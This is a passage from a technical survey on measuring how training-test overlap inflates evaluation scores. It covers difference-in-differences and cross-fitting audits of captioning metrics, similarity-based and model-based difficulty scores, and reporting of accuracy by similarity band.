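The audit covers three collections of human ratings, Polaris, Nebula and Spica, and a metric trained on each: Polos on Polaris, DENEB on Nebula and Pearl on Spica. Later collections reused material from earlier ones, so the Spica training set contains 68.4% of the samples in the Polaris test set, and the Nebula training set contains 50.2%. Nearly all of the duplicates have the same human ratings in both sets, so a metric trained on them has been trained on the test answers.

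Even this count depends on the unit. Polaris stores each rating as a separate sample, and the duplicated captions are those with several ratings. The overlap between the Spica training set and the Polaris test set is only 32% when counted as pairs of an image and a caption.

The papers that introduced these metrics mostly avoided the problem by testing each metric on sets that did not duplicate its training data. The overlap matters when someone tests a metric on another collection, for example Pearl on Polaris.

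Zhang and colleagues use Kendall's τ to measure how well the metric agrees with people. Among pairs of samples that people scored differently, they count the pairs the metric ranks in the same order as people did, subtract those it ranks in the opposite order, and scale the result. They multiply τ by 100 and call each unit a point.

Pearl scored 61.32 on the Polaris test set when trained on the published Spica data. Zhang and colleagues then removed the 13.7% of training samples that occurred in any of their test sets. When they retrained Pearl on the remaining samples, its score fell to 57.61.

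Some of this 3.7-point drop may come from the smaller training set. Pearl also lost 1.1 points on Composite, an older test set with only one duplicated sample among almost 12,000, so memorisation cannot explain that loss.

### Difference-in-differences

To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues measured the drop on three groups of Polaris test samples: those duplicated in the training set, those with only the image in the training set, and those with an unseen image. A general loss of quality should lower the score on every group, while a loss of memorised answers should lower it only on the duplicated samples.

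For each group, let Δ be the τ of the model trained on the published data minus the τ of the model trained without duplicates. The estimated effect of the duplicates is

I = Δ(duplicated) − Δ(unseen image).

This method is called difference-in-differences. Economists use it to estimate a policy's effect by subtracting the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one. Here, the change on the unseen images shows how much the model would have changed anyway.

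Zhang and colleagues also controlled more directly for the amount of data. In the *matched removal*, they removed as many training samples as before, but chose ones similar to the duplicates in their number of ratings and range of scores. None of the removed samples occurred in a test set, so the duplicates stayed in the training data. If Pearl's advantage came from having more data, it should have disappeared after this removal. DENEB used a simpler control, removing the same number of samples at random.

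Every version was trained three times from different random starting points. The table gives each version's average gain, in points, over the version without duplicates, with its 95% interval.

| Metric and training data | Gain on duplicated samples | Gain on unseen images | Difference (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl, published data | +6.45 | +1.20 | +5.24 [4.08, 6.42] |
| Pearl, matched removal | +7.37 | +0.18 | +7.19 [6.09, 8.31] |
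| DENEB, published data | +0.92 | +0.59 | +0.33 [−0.10, 0.76] |
| DENEB, random removal | +0.68 | +0.34 | +0.34 [0.02, 0.67] |

Pearl's gain clearly comes from the duplicates. Although matched removal left it with less training data, it kept the full gain on duplicated samples, while its gain on unseen images almost disappeared. For DENEB, the main interval includes zero, but the random-removal interval just excludes it, so a small effect is plausible. Both intervals stay below one point.

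The result for shared images is less clear. When only the image was in the training data, Pearl's gain was almost zero (+0.07), but this is weak evidence that sharing an image is harmless. Of those samples, 84% had the lowest possible human score, so most pairs were ties, which τ excludes, and nearly any model could order the rest. Among the samples above the lowest score, the gain was 2.6 points, similar to the 2.2 points on unseen images. The groups are small, so an effect of a few points remains possible.

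The same method works with two separate tests if one of them is clean. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) added test sentences from a 2023 translation competition to the training data of language models. If the extra sentences had only made the models better translators, scores on the 2024 competition's test should have risen as much as scores on the 2023 test. When the training data included both the original sentences and their translations, the average gain was up to 26 BLEU points larger on the 2023 test than on the 2024 test. BLEU measures similarity to a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When the training data included only the originals or only the translations, the gains on the two tests hardly differed.

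Difference-in-differences misses any gain that spreads to the other samples, as most of the gain did in the MuSR experiment described earlier. Whether this spillover counts as inflation depends partly on the definition. Wei and colleagues treat it as generalisation and do not correct for it.

### Cross-fitting

Retraining Pearl on several versions of its data takes a lot of compute, and each version contains different data. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used cross-fitting with simpler models. This method builds on Feldman and Zhang's idea of comparing models trained with and without a given example.

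They split the training images into five parts and trained five models, each on four of the parts. For any duplicated test sample, four models have seen the image and one has not. They trained all five in the same way on roughly equal amounts of data, so a consistent difference between the models' scores on that sample must come from having seen it. The effect of having seen the samples is the average τ of the models that saw them minus the τ of the models that did not.

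Two of the models, a ridge regression and a three-layer neural network, used the same embeddings as input. Ridge regression multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results, with a penalty on large weights. The table gives both models' gains, in points, on duplicated samples.

| Training set and test set | Test samples duplicated | Copies of each duplicated pair | Ridge regression | Three-layer network |
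|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebula, tested on Polaris | 50.2% | 1 | +2.0 [1.7, 2.3] | +3.2 [2.5, 3.8] |
| Spica, tested on Polaris | 68.4% | 6.4 | +2.1 [2.0, 2.4] | +8.4 [7.7, 9.1] |
| Polaris, tested on Spica | 43.3% | 6.4 | +3.2 [2.7, 3.7] | +10.7 [9.4, 12.1] |
| Polaris, tested on Nebula | 24.4% | 6.4 | +5.6 [4.9, 6.3] | +21.4 [19.4, 23.4] |

As a check, Zhang and colleagues calculated the same difference for test images that none of the five models had seen. It should be zero, and it was always within 0.4 points of zero.

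The network gained more than the ridge regression in every row. The largest gain came with the smallest overlap, but the test sets store their ratings differently, so comparisons between them are rough.

### The gain after each pass over the data

If the duplicates raise the score through memorisation, the gain should grow as the model trains on them more often. Training usually involves several passes, called epochs, over the data, and Zhang and colleagues tested Pearl after each one.

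On the duplicated test samples, the versions trained with duplicates were ahead by 2.5 points after the first epoch, about 7 after the third, and 10.4 after the fifth. The last figure is less certain because only one run with duplicates and one without lasted that long. On all other test samples, the averages with and without duplicates stayed within half a point of each other. A general lack of data is unlikely to explain why the versions trained without duplicates fell further behind after every epoch on exactly the samples they had not seen.

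For DENEB, the lead grew from 0.1 points to at most 0.9.

These curves also show how much the inflation depends on when training stops. Pearl's training program keeps the version of the model that scores best on a separate validation set, but validation scores varied by at most half a point between epochs. A tiny difference in validation score can therefore determine whether the final model's score is inflated by 2.5 points or by several times as much.

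Because the duplicated captions were not randomly selected, Zhang and colleagues say that the results support memorisation but do not prove it. Still, the matched removal, the clean check on unseen images and the growth with each epoch all point to memorisation, so it is hard to think of another explanation for the Pearl results.

### Why the same duplicates are worth more to some models

Pearl and DENEB were both trained on the test ratings, but Pearl gained far more from the overlap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the model's capacity to memorise and the number of repetitions.

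Capacity matters because fitting one sample can interfere with fitting others. The ridge regression has one weight for each of its 9,984 input numbers, and training can't move its score for one caption closer to the human rating without changing weights that also affect every other caption. The network has about 23 million weights in its first layer alone, so training can adjust its score for one caption with much less effect on the others.

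Repetition matters because each training step on a sample pushes the model's output towards that sample's rating. Spica stores each rating separately, so Pearl trained on a duplicated pair 6.4 times per epoch on average. Nebula stores one average rating per pair, so DENEB trained on it once per epoch. In cross-fitting, the network gained 8.4 points from Spica's duplicates and 3.2 from Nebula's. The ridge regression gained about 2 points from either, which suggests that repetition helps little when the model lacks the capacity to memorise.

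Experiments with language models show the same two effects. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained the paired models used in the simulated MMLU tests described earlier. They randomly assigned each test question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. Random insertion is the strongest design because the duplicated questions are no easier or harder on average than the others. Even simply comparing duplicated and new questions therefore gives a fair measure of inflation, apart from any spillover.

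A single copy of the test questions was enough to raise accuracy on three of the tests in models trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Models with 8 billion parameters memorised questions after fewer copies than models with 1 billion. The effect was weaker when the training data increased to 500 billion tokens and the number of copies stayed the same. Models did not retain text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but they memorised more when it all appeared in the last quarter.

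In translation experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues, overlap inflated scores by as much as 30 BLEU points, and the inflation was 2.5 times as large with 8 billion parameters as with 1 billion. Even deliberate training on test data does not guarantee a perfect score. *Gaperon* (2025) added benchmark test data to the last stage of training a French-English model, and the scores rose less than expected.

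The inflation can also change after training, depending on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. At temperature 0, Schaeffer and colleagues' small models could recite memorised solutions. At temperature 1, the score of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of up to 40, to the level of uncontaminated models. Randomness disrupts recitation because one wrong word can lead the model away from the memorised text.

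### From an overlap count to a correction

An overlap count therefore isn't enough to calculate how many points to subtract from a score. If every duplicate inflated the score equally, DENEB's inflation on the Polaris test would be about three-quarters of Pearl's, since the overlaps are 50.2% and 68.4%. The measured effect on duplicated samples is about a sixteenth as large and may be zero.

Using the same sample weights for every model has the same problem. For instance, giving all duplicated samples half weight treats Pearl and DENEB alike, although only Pearl gained much from them. The correction has to be estimated separately for each model, and even for the same model it may change with the number of epochs or the temperature.

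Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for a correction by ranking a metric only if they have a version trained without the test samples. Such a version isn't always available. Rigel's developers, who also trained their metric on Spica, released the finished model but no training code, so Zhang and colleagues could only compare it with a general-purpose model that had no training on the human ratings. Rigel's lead over that model was 2.2 points on duplicated samples and 1.7 on unseen images, which is not a significant difference. But the same comparison revealed only about half of Pearl's known inflation, so Rigel's score could still be too high by a few points.

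## Scoring a sample's difficulty by its similarity to the training data

Retraining often takes too much compute, but measuring how closely each test sample resembles the training data requires only the two datasets. In *Our Evaluation Metric Needs an Update to Encourage Generalization*, Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2020) used this resemblance to score difficulty, assuming that test samples less similar to the training data are more difficult. They wanted to see how well a model performs on OOD data without finding a separate OOD test set, which is a broader aim than correcting for duplicates.

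### From similarity to difficulty

The method uses semantic textual similarity, a number that says how close two texts are in meaning. For each test sample, it has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity between the test sample and every training sample.
2. Sort the training samples from most to least similar.
3. Average the similarities of the top b%.
4. Treat a low average as a sign of difficulty.

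The average from step 3 is the sample's similarity score, which the WOOD score turns into a weight.

None of these steps uses the correct answers or a tested model's output. In a later version of the work, *'Hardness' of Samples Need to be Quantified for a Reliable Evaluation System* (2022), Mishra and colleagues argue that people can often tell a question is hard without knowing its answer, so a difficulty score should not need the answer either. This lets developers score samples before paying anyone to label them. They suggest labelling only samples with a similarity below about 0.7, since a model trained on plenty of similar data would gain little from the rest.

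### How many neighbours to average

The result depends heavily on b. Suppose a training set has ten film reviews. Test review A is a lightly edited copy of one of them and has little in common with the others. Review B is fairly similar to half of the training set, and review C is slightly similar to all of it.

| Test review | Similarity to each training review | Nearest neighbour | Average of top 30% | Average of all |
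|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.40, 0.38, 0.36, 0.35, 0.33, 0.32, 0.30, 0.30, 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.75, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68, 0.65, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.48, 0.47, 0.46, 0.45, 0.42, 0.40, 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

A is the easiest of the three when scored by its nearest neighbour, but the hardest when scored by the average of all ten. The scores also move closer together as b grows, with the difference between the highest and lowest falling from 0.46 for the nearest neighbour to 0.21 for the top 30% and 0.10 for the full average.

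For cosine similarity, a little algebra shows why. Let e be the test sample's embedding and t₁ to tₙ the embeddings of the n training samples, all scaled to length 1. The average similarity is then

(e·t₁ + e·t₂ + … + e·tₙ) / n = e·t̄,

where t̄ is the average of the training embeddings. At b = 100%, the score therefore depends only on how well the test sample lines up with the average of the training data. Its nearest neighbours hardly matter, and most film reviews are about equally close to the average film review. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, saw this in their data. As b approached 100%, the scores moved towards 0.5 and their variance fell.

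Even when b is small, a duplicate can have little effect on the score. IMDb, one of the datasets in these experiments, has 25,000 training reviews, so the top 1% is 250 reviews. If a test review's 250 nearest neighbours each have a similarity of 0.6 and an exact copy replaces one of them, the average rises by only 0.4/250 = 0.0016. The five-neighbour average of Kambhatla and colleagues would rise by 0.08. With b at 1% or more of a large training set, the score measures how well the training data covers texts of a certain kind, and it is almost useless for detecting whether the model trained on a copy of the test sample.

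Mishra and colleagues treat b as a setting that depends on the task and don't recommend a value. Anyone who picks b by checking which value best predicts a model's errors needs labels and model answers after all.

### The evidence from film reviews

The researchers tested ten models on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from SST-2, which has short excerpts from professional critics, and IMDb, which has full-length reviews by members of the public. The simplest model was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Six used word2vec or GloVe, two standard sets of word embeddings, and combined the words of a review in one of three ways. The other three were BERT-Base, BERT-Large and RoBERTa, which are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. For each test sample, the researchers computed the similarity score with nine values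 of b: 1, 5, 10, 25, 30, 40, 50, 75 and 100%.

In the 2020 paper, the models trained on SST-2, and IMDb was the OOD test set. As the similarity score fell, three things happened:

- the models made more errors;
- they were less confident when they were right;
- they were more confident when they were wrong.

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer. The last pattern is the most worrying in practice, because a model's confidence would then be a poor indicator of its errors on unfamiliar samples.

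The 2022 paper also describes the reverse setup, with IMDb for training and SST-2 as the OOD test set, and reports much the same patterns. If this was a separate experiment, it strengthens the evidence considerably. But one sentence in the method description still refers to SST-2 training samples, so it isn't entirely clear which training set the test samples were compared with.

The link between similarity and errors held mainly for the transformers, which showed it on both datasets. The models with word2vec embeddings showed it only on IMDb. Mishra and colleagues suggest that transformers may be better at memorising their training data. Another possible reason is that the similarity scores came from BERT. BERT and its close relative RoBERTa may process texts with high BERT-based similarity in similar ways, but a bag-of-words model may not.

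Even for transformers, the error rate did not always rise as similarity fell. When the researchers divided the test samples into seven groups by similarity, BERT-Base and RoBERTa each made fewer errors on a less similar group than on a more similar one for some values of b. Both papers present the pattern in graphs but do not quantify its strength. They show that similarity and errors are related for some models on one easy task, which is far too little evidence to support a general measure of difficulty.

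Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, compared whole datasets. They trained BERT on each of twelve datasets, tested it on that dataset and two others for the same task, and checked whether accuracy was higher when the test set was more similar to the training set. It often was, but each correlation rests on only three points. The sentiment results also look wrong. BERT trained on IMDb got 17% right on SST-2, where guessing would get about 50%. A model that is wrong this consistently has learned to tell the two classes apart, so the two datasets most likely code "positive" and "negative" in opposite ways. Reversing the labels would raise the accuracy to 83%.

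### Tests on newer models

There seems to be no published test of this exact score on a model newer than RoBERTa (2019). Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) came closest in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*. They tested code-writing language models on MBPP and on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems. For each problem, they searched the training data for the programs most similar to the reference solution and averaged the ten highest similarities. They measured similarity in wording and similarity in structure, which ignores changes such as renamed variables, and used the higher of the two.

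StarCoderBase, with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP problems most similar to the training data and 22% of the least similar tenth. On HumanEval, it solved 75% and 31% of the corresponding groups. The groups are small, with 50 problems each on MBPP and about 16 on HumanEval, but the 50-point gap on MBPP is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The similar problems might have been easier, so Riddell and colleagues used a second model as a control. StarCoderBase's training data contained a perfect match, in wording or structure, for 104 of the 500 MBPP problems. It solved 71.2% of these and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, which trained on a different collection, solved only 11.5% of the same 104 problems and 19.6% of all 500, so the 104 were not easy in general. This is better evidence than the film reviews, but the control covers only the perfect matches. The method also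 requires the correct answer to every test question.

*To See is Not to Master* (2026) reports no such effect in fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on a narrower task. The researchers trained models on synthetic exercises to write code with unfamiliar software libraries. Removing the exercises most similar to the test problems led to nearly the same performance as removing exercises at random, at every size of training set. The similar exercises helped no more than the others, plausibly because they shared a topic with the test problems without giving away solutions, unlike StarCoderBase's perfect matches, which did.

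### Close neighbours with a different label

A similarity score that ignores labels rates a test sample as easy even if its closest neighbours have a different correct answer. *Identifying Semantically Difficult Samples to Improve Text Classification* (Mujumdar, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a collection of tweets to airlines. One tweet thanking American Airlines is labelled "neutral", while another thanking US Airways in the same words is labelled "positive". If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, the test tweet would have a very high similarity score, but a model that copied its neighbour's label would get it wrong.

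To measure how much this matters, Kambhatla and colleagues split each test set by whether a sample's nearest training sample had the same label. Within each part, they compared RoBERTa's accuracy on the 30% of samples least similar to the training data with its accuracy on the 30% most similar. The test sets included ANLI, which has the same task as MNLI but uses examples that people wrote to fool models; MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases; and TweetEval, where the task is to decide whether a tweet is positive or negative.

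| Dataset | Same label: least similar | Same label: most similar | Different label: least similar | Different label: most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 73.5% | 80.2% | 79.2% | 77.2% |
| ANLI | 63.5% | 67.2% | 60.3% | 49.2% |
| MNLI | 92.5% | 93.3% | 89.4% | 86.4% |
| MRPC | 90.5% | 92.8% | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| TweetEval | 96.3% | 98.1% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| SST-2 | 97.6% | 99.5% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
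| AG News | 98.2% | 98.5% | 73.2% | 65.5% |
| IMDb | 95.7% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 92.3% |

When the labels agreed, RoBERTa was more accurate on the more similar samples in all eight datasets. When the labels disagreed, it was less accurate on the more similar samples in five of the eight, by as much as 11 points on ANLI. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that the model generalised too readily from the nearest training sample.

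SST-2 and IMDb are among the three datasets where similarity to the training data did not lower accuracy, so film reviews were a favourable choice for testing the score. Even on SST-2, whether the nearest neighbour had the same label mattered more than how similar it was. RoBERTa got 98.7% of samples right when the labels matched and 88.6% when they did not. Among samples with matching labels, accuracy differed by only 2 points between the most and least similar groups.

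Mujumdar and colleagues' own difficulty score takes the labels into account. It compares each sample with every other and adds up a penalty for each pair. If x is the pair's cosine similarity, the penalty is

1 / (1 + e^(5 − 10x)) for different labels, and 1 / (1 + e^(10x − 5)) for the same label.

At x = 0.95, a pair with different labels adds 0.99 and a pair with the same label adds 0.01. The difficulty score therefore rises most when similar texts have different labels or dissimilar texts have the same label. The researchers used the score to clean training data. In most of their 13 datasets, a classifier did better after they removed the 1–5% of training samples with the highest scores, but removing 10% or 20% usually made it worse. The same calculation would work on a test sample, but it would need the sample's label.

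### Length, wrong labels and hard problems

Similarity also depends on features that have little to do with difficulty, such as length. An SST-2 sample is often a single sentence, while an IMDb review can have several paragraphs. A short text and a long one may have different embeddings even if they express the same opinion equally clearly. The 2022 paper found that IMDb test samples were more similar to the training data than SST-2 samples were, and presented this as a way to separate familiar data from OOD data. But the method may partly have separated long texts from short ones. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their score may miss differences in style, topic, vocabulary and length, and suggest adding similarities between single words and short runs of words.

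If a test sample has the wrong label, a good model will give the right answer and be marked wrong. A similarity score may still rate the sample as easy because it has many close neighbours. Kambhatla and colleagues examined 100 test samples whose nearest neighbour had a different label, and in most cases one of the two labels was ambiguous or wrong. In AG News, for example, one report that Intel had doubled its dividend was labelled "business" and another "science and technology". Wrong or ambiguous labels therefore probably explain some of the errors on close neighbours in the table above.

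A problem can also be hard even when the training data contains many similar solutions. Riddell and colleagues describe an MBPP problem that asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) + ..., down to zero. StarCoderBase's training data had at least ten programs similar to the solution, but the model wrote a program that added up all the whole numbers below n. The difficulty was in understanding the description, which comparing solutions does not measure.

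In some tasks, a sample is harder when many training samples resemble it. *CLASS* (2025) describes a system that matches molecules with written descriptions. The system counts how many other training samples are similar to each one and treats a high count as a sign of difficulty, because the model has to tell the similar molecules apart. A score that rates samples as easier when they resemble more of the training data would rank these samples in the opposite order.

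A sample can be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy. A review of an obscure documentary about lichens may have no close neighbours, but if it contains "I hated every minute", almost any sentiment model will classify it correctly.

### Difficulty scores that use models' answers

*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) divides difficulty measures into those that use properties of the data, such as similarity to other samples, and those that use a model's behaviour. The second group measures more directly how hard a sample is for models. Its main weakness is circularity, because if a model's own answers are used to identify the hard samples, the model will score low on them partly by definition.

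**Success rate of simple classifiers.** Mishra and Arunkumar trained four simple classifiers on the training set and scored each test sample by the share of them that got it right. This measures how well superficial patterns predict the answer, such as the word "not" indicating a negative review. With four classifiers, the score can take only five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. In another version, they repeatedly trained two simple classifiers on random parts of the test set and checked them on the rest, which gives finer-grained scores. The score becomes circular when the models under test include the simple classifiers or similar models, because a sample that all four got wrong is hard for those four by definition. A larger model may find the same sample easy.

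**Confidence.** A model's probability for its chosen answer measures how certain it is and needs no labels. But scoring difficulty this way gives each model its own set of hard samples, so two models' scores on "hard" samples cover different samples. An overconfident model would have few hard samples, even if it got many wrong. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) proposes a more robust measure for images, the amount of disagreement within a group of trained models, which also needs no labels. The images with the most disagreement contributed most to the drop in accuracy on out-of-distribution data.

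If the samples are labeled, researchers can instead use the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) compares this probability when the model is given the input and when the input is blank. If the input barely raises the probability, the sample is hard for that type of model. Human annotators also agreed less often about the harder samples, which suggests that some of this difficulty is in the samples themselves. However, difficulty for models is only loosely related to difficulty for people. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2020) compared classifiers' confidence with annotators' agreement on two sets of sentence pairs and concluded that they may capture different notions of difficulty.

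**Training dynamics** scores are based on how a model learns during training, for instance how early it gets a sample right. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) measured this for 300 examples, each with a better and a worse answer to the same request. Models learned the examples in a consistent order across ten runs, which differed in training data and used language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. At least among these models, then, this kind of difficulty does not depend only on the particular training run. But computing these scores requires training a model and knowing the answers, and Mishra and colleagues object that a sample that is easy for one model may be difficult for another.

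Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *ILDAE*, take nearly the opposite position from the similarity papers, although Mishra and Baral worked on both. They argue that difficulty scores have to come from models, because people and machines find different things hard. They trained RoBERTa in twelve ways, seven with different amounts of training data and five with different shares of deliberately wrong labels. They saved each version after each of ten epochs, which gave 120 models. A sample's difficulty score is

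difficulty = 1 − (average probability that the 120 models gave to the correct answer).

To avoid circularity, Varshney and colleagues excluded RoBERTa from the models they then tested. The accuracy of 27 other models fell steadily as the difficulty score rose, so the score was not specific to RoBERTa. However, many of the 27 were closely related to RoBERTa and may share its weaknesses.

Scores that use a sample's label rate mislabelled samples as very hard. Varshney and colleagues used their score to find faulty samples in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The 27 models averaged 13.7% accuracy on these samples before the researchers repaired them and 69.9% afterwards. Giving the samples extra weight before the repair would have penalised models for correct answers.

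**Item response theory.** Test designers developed this method for examinations. It estimates people's abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from a table of who answered what correctly. In the simplest version, a person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(d − θ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and when ability is 2 units higher, the chance is 88%. If language models take the test instead of people, the difficulty, d, measures how hard a question is for that group of models and may change when new models are added.

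Measuring difficulty from people's answers avoids the circularity. *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (2017) estimated the difficulties of 180 SNLI sentence pairs from about 1,000 annotator responses, so no model influenced them. But as Varshney and colleagues point out, what is hard for people may be easy for a model.

Defining difficulty by one model's errors can distort comparisons with that model. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025) ran the language model QwQ-32B 16 times on each of 3,675 medical questions and divided them into five difficulty levels by how often it was right. The researchers chose the boundaries so that its accuracy fell roughly evenly from level to level, so that decline is not evidence about the model. The other models' accuracy also fell, which suggests that the levels reflect more than QwQ-32B's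 particular weaknesses. But part of another model's lead over QwQ-32B at the hardest level comes from choosing questions that QwQ-32B got wrong, because a model of equal overall ability with different weaknesses would also appear to be ahead there.

### Memorised questions look easy

Model-based difficulty scores are also a problem when correcting for overlap, because a model that has memorised a hard question will answer it correctly and with high confidence, making the question look easy. Scores from a group of models would have the same problem if all of them had trained on the leaked question.

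When the training data are secret, a model's ability to recall a question can stand in for similarity to the training data. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested whether twelve language models could reconstruct questions from three medical benchmarks. On average, the models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without a list of choices. Unlike similarity to a shared collection of text, this method measures familiarity for each model separately. But the questions a model can reconstruct may simply be easier.

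## Reporting accuracy at each level of similarity

A weighted score combines a model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar samples into one number, so it helps to look at those accuracies separately first. The simplest way is to divide the test samples into bands by similarity score and report the accuracy in each band. If a model's accuracy is the same in every band, weighting the bands differently won't change its score, and if one model is the most accurate in every band, it will have the highest score whatever the weights.

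### Two models that swap places

Suppose 600 of a test's 1,000 samples have high similarity to the training data, 300 have medium similarity and 100 have low similarity. Models A and B trained on the same data, so each sample has the same similarity level for both.

| Similarity band | Samples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 98% | 93% |
| Middle | 300 | 80% | 82% |
| Low | 100 | 50% | 62% |
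| All | 1,000 | 87.8% | 86.6% |

Model A gets 588 + 240 + 50 = 878 samples right and B gets 558 + 246 + 62 = 866. A's overall lead of 1.2 points comes entirely from the high band, where it is 5 points ahead. That band is 60% of the test, so A gains 3 points overall. B's leads of 2 and 12 points in the other two bands offset only 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.8 of those points. Someone whose data look like the training data should probably choose A, and someone with unfamiliar data should probably choose B.

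Accuracy by band doesn't show why the models differ. Model A may have memorised more duplicates or learned the common kinds of sample better. The fall in accuracy from band to band doesn't measure inflation, and neither does the gap between duplicated and new samples.

### How many samples a band needs

If a model gets a share p of a band's n samples right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

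For model A, the margin is about 1 point in the high band and 10 points in the low band. Reducing the margin to 5 points at 50% accuracy takes about 385 samples.

The margins of error for A's 50% and B's 62% overlap, but both models answered the same 100 samples, so it is better to compare them on the samples that exactly one of them got right. If B alone was right on 18 and A alone on 6, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If the counts were 31 and 19, it would happen about 12% of the time. B leads by 12 points in both cases, so it is worth publishing each model's answers to each sample as well as the accuracies.

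In practice, low-similarity bands often contain far fewer than 100 test samples. *Rethinking the Generalization of Drug Target Affinity Prediction Algorithms* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that predict how strongly a molecule acts on a given protein. For the protein EGFR, the test set was a random fifth of the data, 873 molecules. The best model's average error was 0.60 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 4. On molecules with a similarity score below 1/3, its error was 1.30, or a factor of 20. Only 16 molecules scored that low, so leaving them out would lower the overall error only to 0.59.

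When a band contains few test molecules, the error measured on it can also be misleadingly low. For another protein, carbonic anhydrase II, a random split put only 8 of 915 test molecules in the lowest band. One model's error on those 8 was 0.59, the same as its error on the whole test, so it seemed to handle unfamiliar molecules well. Zhang and colleagues then used an optimisation program to choose a test set with roughly a third of its molecules in each band. The lowest band now had 244 molecules, and the model's error on them was 1.05. They had to retrain the model for the new split, which may have made it slightly worse, but its errors in the other two bands rose by only about 0.06.

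The same experiment shows how much an overall score depends on the mix of samples. For a third protein, BACE1, the balanced split raised the same model's overall error from 0.48 to 0.75. But the error rose by at most 0.02 in any band, and it fell in the lowest one. The overall error rose because the test set had more unfamiliar molecules.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Which samples fall into each equal-width band depends on the scale of the similarity measure. The drug study used the Tanimoto coefficient, which is the Jaccard similarity of two molecules' structural features, and also tried the Dice coefficient and Sokal similarity. All three rank pairs of molecules in the same order but spread them differently between 0 and 1. For example, a pair with a Tanimoto coefficient of 0.5 scores 0.67 on Dice and 0.33 on Sokal.

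With boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3, the same 33 EGFR molecules make up the lowest band under Sokal and the middle band under Dice. Dice's lowest band is empty, so a report using Dice would contain no evidence about "low-similarity" molecules, even though the model's error on these 33 was twice its overall error.

Bands based on rank, such as the least similar 10%, avoid this problem and contain enough samples if the test is large. But the least similar 10% of one test may be closer to the training data than the average sample of another, so it helps to report each band's range of similarity scores along with its number of samples. Ranks also don't help when two similarity measures give different orders, as can happen when they are based on different features of the molecules. Choosing the boundaries before looking at the accuracies prevents a researcher from picking, even unintentionally, the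 ones that show the largest drop.

### Bands in a fixed test set

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, used similarity bands to evaluate models that predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein with a small molecule, called a ligand, attached. Their test set, Runs N' Poses, has 2,600 structures released after the training cutoff of AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. A structure gets a high similarity score only if some training structure has both a similar binding pocket and a ligand in a similar position. The researchers calculated each model's success rate in each band, with a 95% interval from 1,000 random resamples of the band.

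All four models did worse on structures less similar to their training data. The share of successful predictions that also passed a set of physical plausibility checks did not follow this pattern. It was 67% in the lower half of the similarity range and 72% in the upper half, a difference within the margin of error.

Many of the successes in the low-similarity bands involved ligands that had more than 100 close relatives in the training data, usually bound to other proteins. These structures had low similarity scores because the combination of pocket and ligand position was new. With these ligands excluded, the success rate fell more steadily as similarity decreased.

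The test also contained groups of closely related structures, including 171 of a single coronavirus protein. Closely related structures provide much less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so intervals that treat them as independent are too narrow. Škrinjar and colleagues repeated the analysis with one structure from each group and saw the same trend.

Bands also help compare models with different training data. Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, was trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries. Škrinjar and colleagues measured how similar the test structures were to each model's own training data. More test structures fell in the high-similarity bands for Boltz-2 than for Boltz-1, but the extra data did not seem to help Boltz-2 with unfamiliar structures. A newer model can therefore get a higher overall score just because more of the test resembles its training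 data.

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that such models can accurately predict the positions of ligands unlike those in their training data. In 489 structures of a viral protein, AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 put 90–92% of the ligands in the right area, compared with 80% for a conventional docking program. The two results may be compatible, because finding the right area is easier than predicting the exact position, and Škrinjar and colleagues also found that locating the pocket was not the main difficulty. An unfamiliar ligand may also bind in a way that resembles examples in the training data.

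### SPECTRA: a new model for each level of overlap

If a random test set has too few unfamiliar samples, researchers can create splits that have more. The best-known method is SPECTRA, which Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, designed for genetic and protein data:

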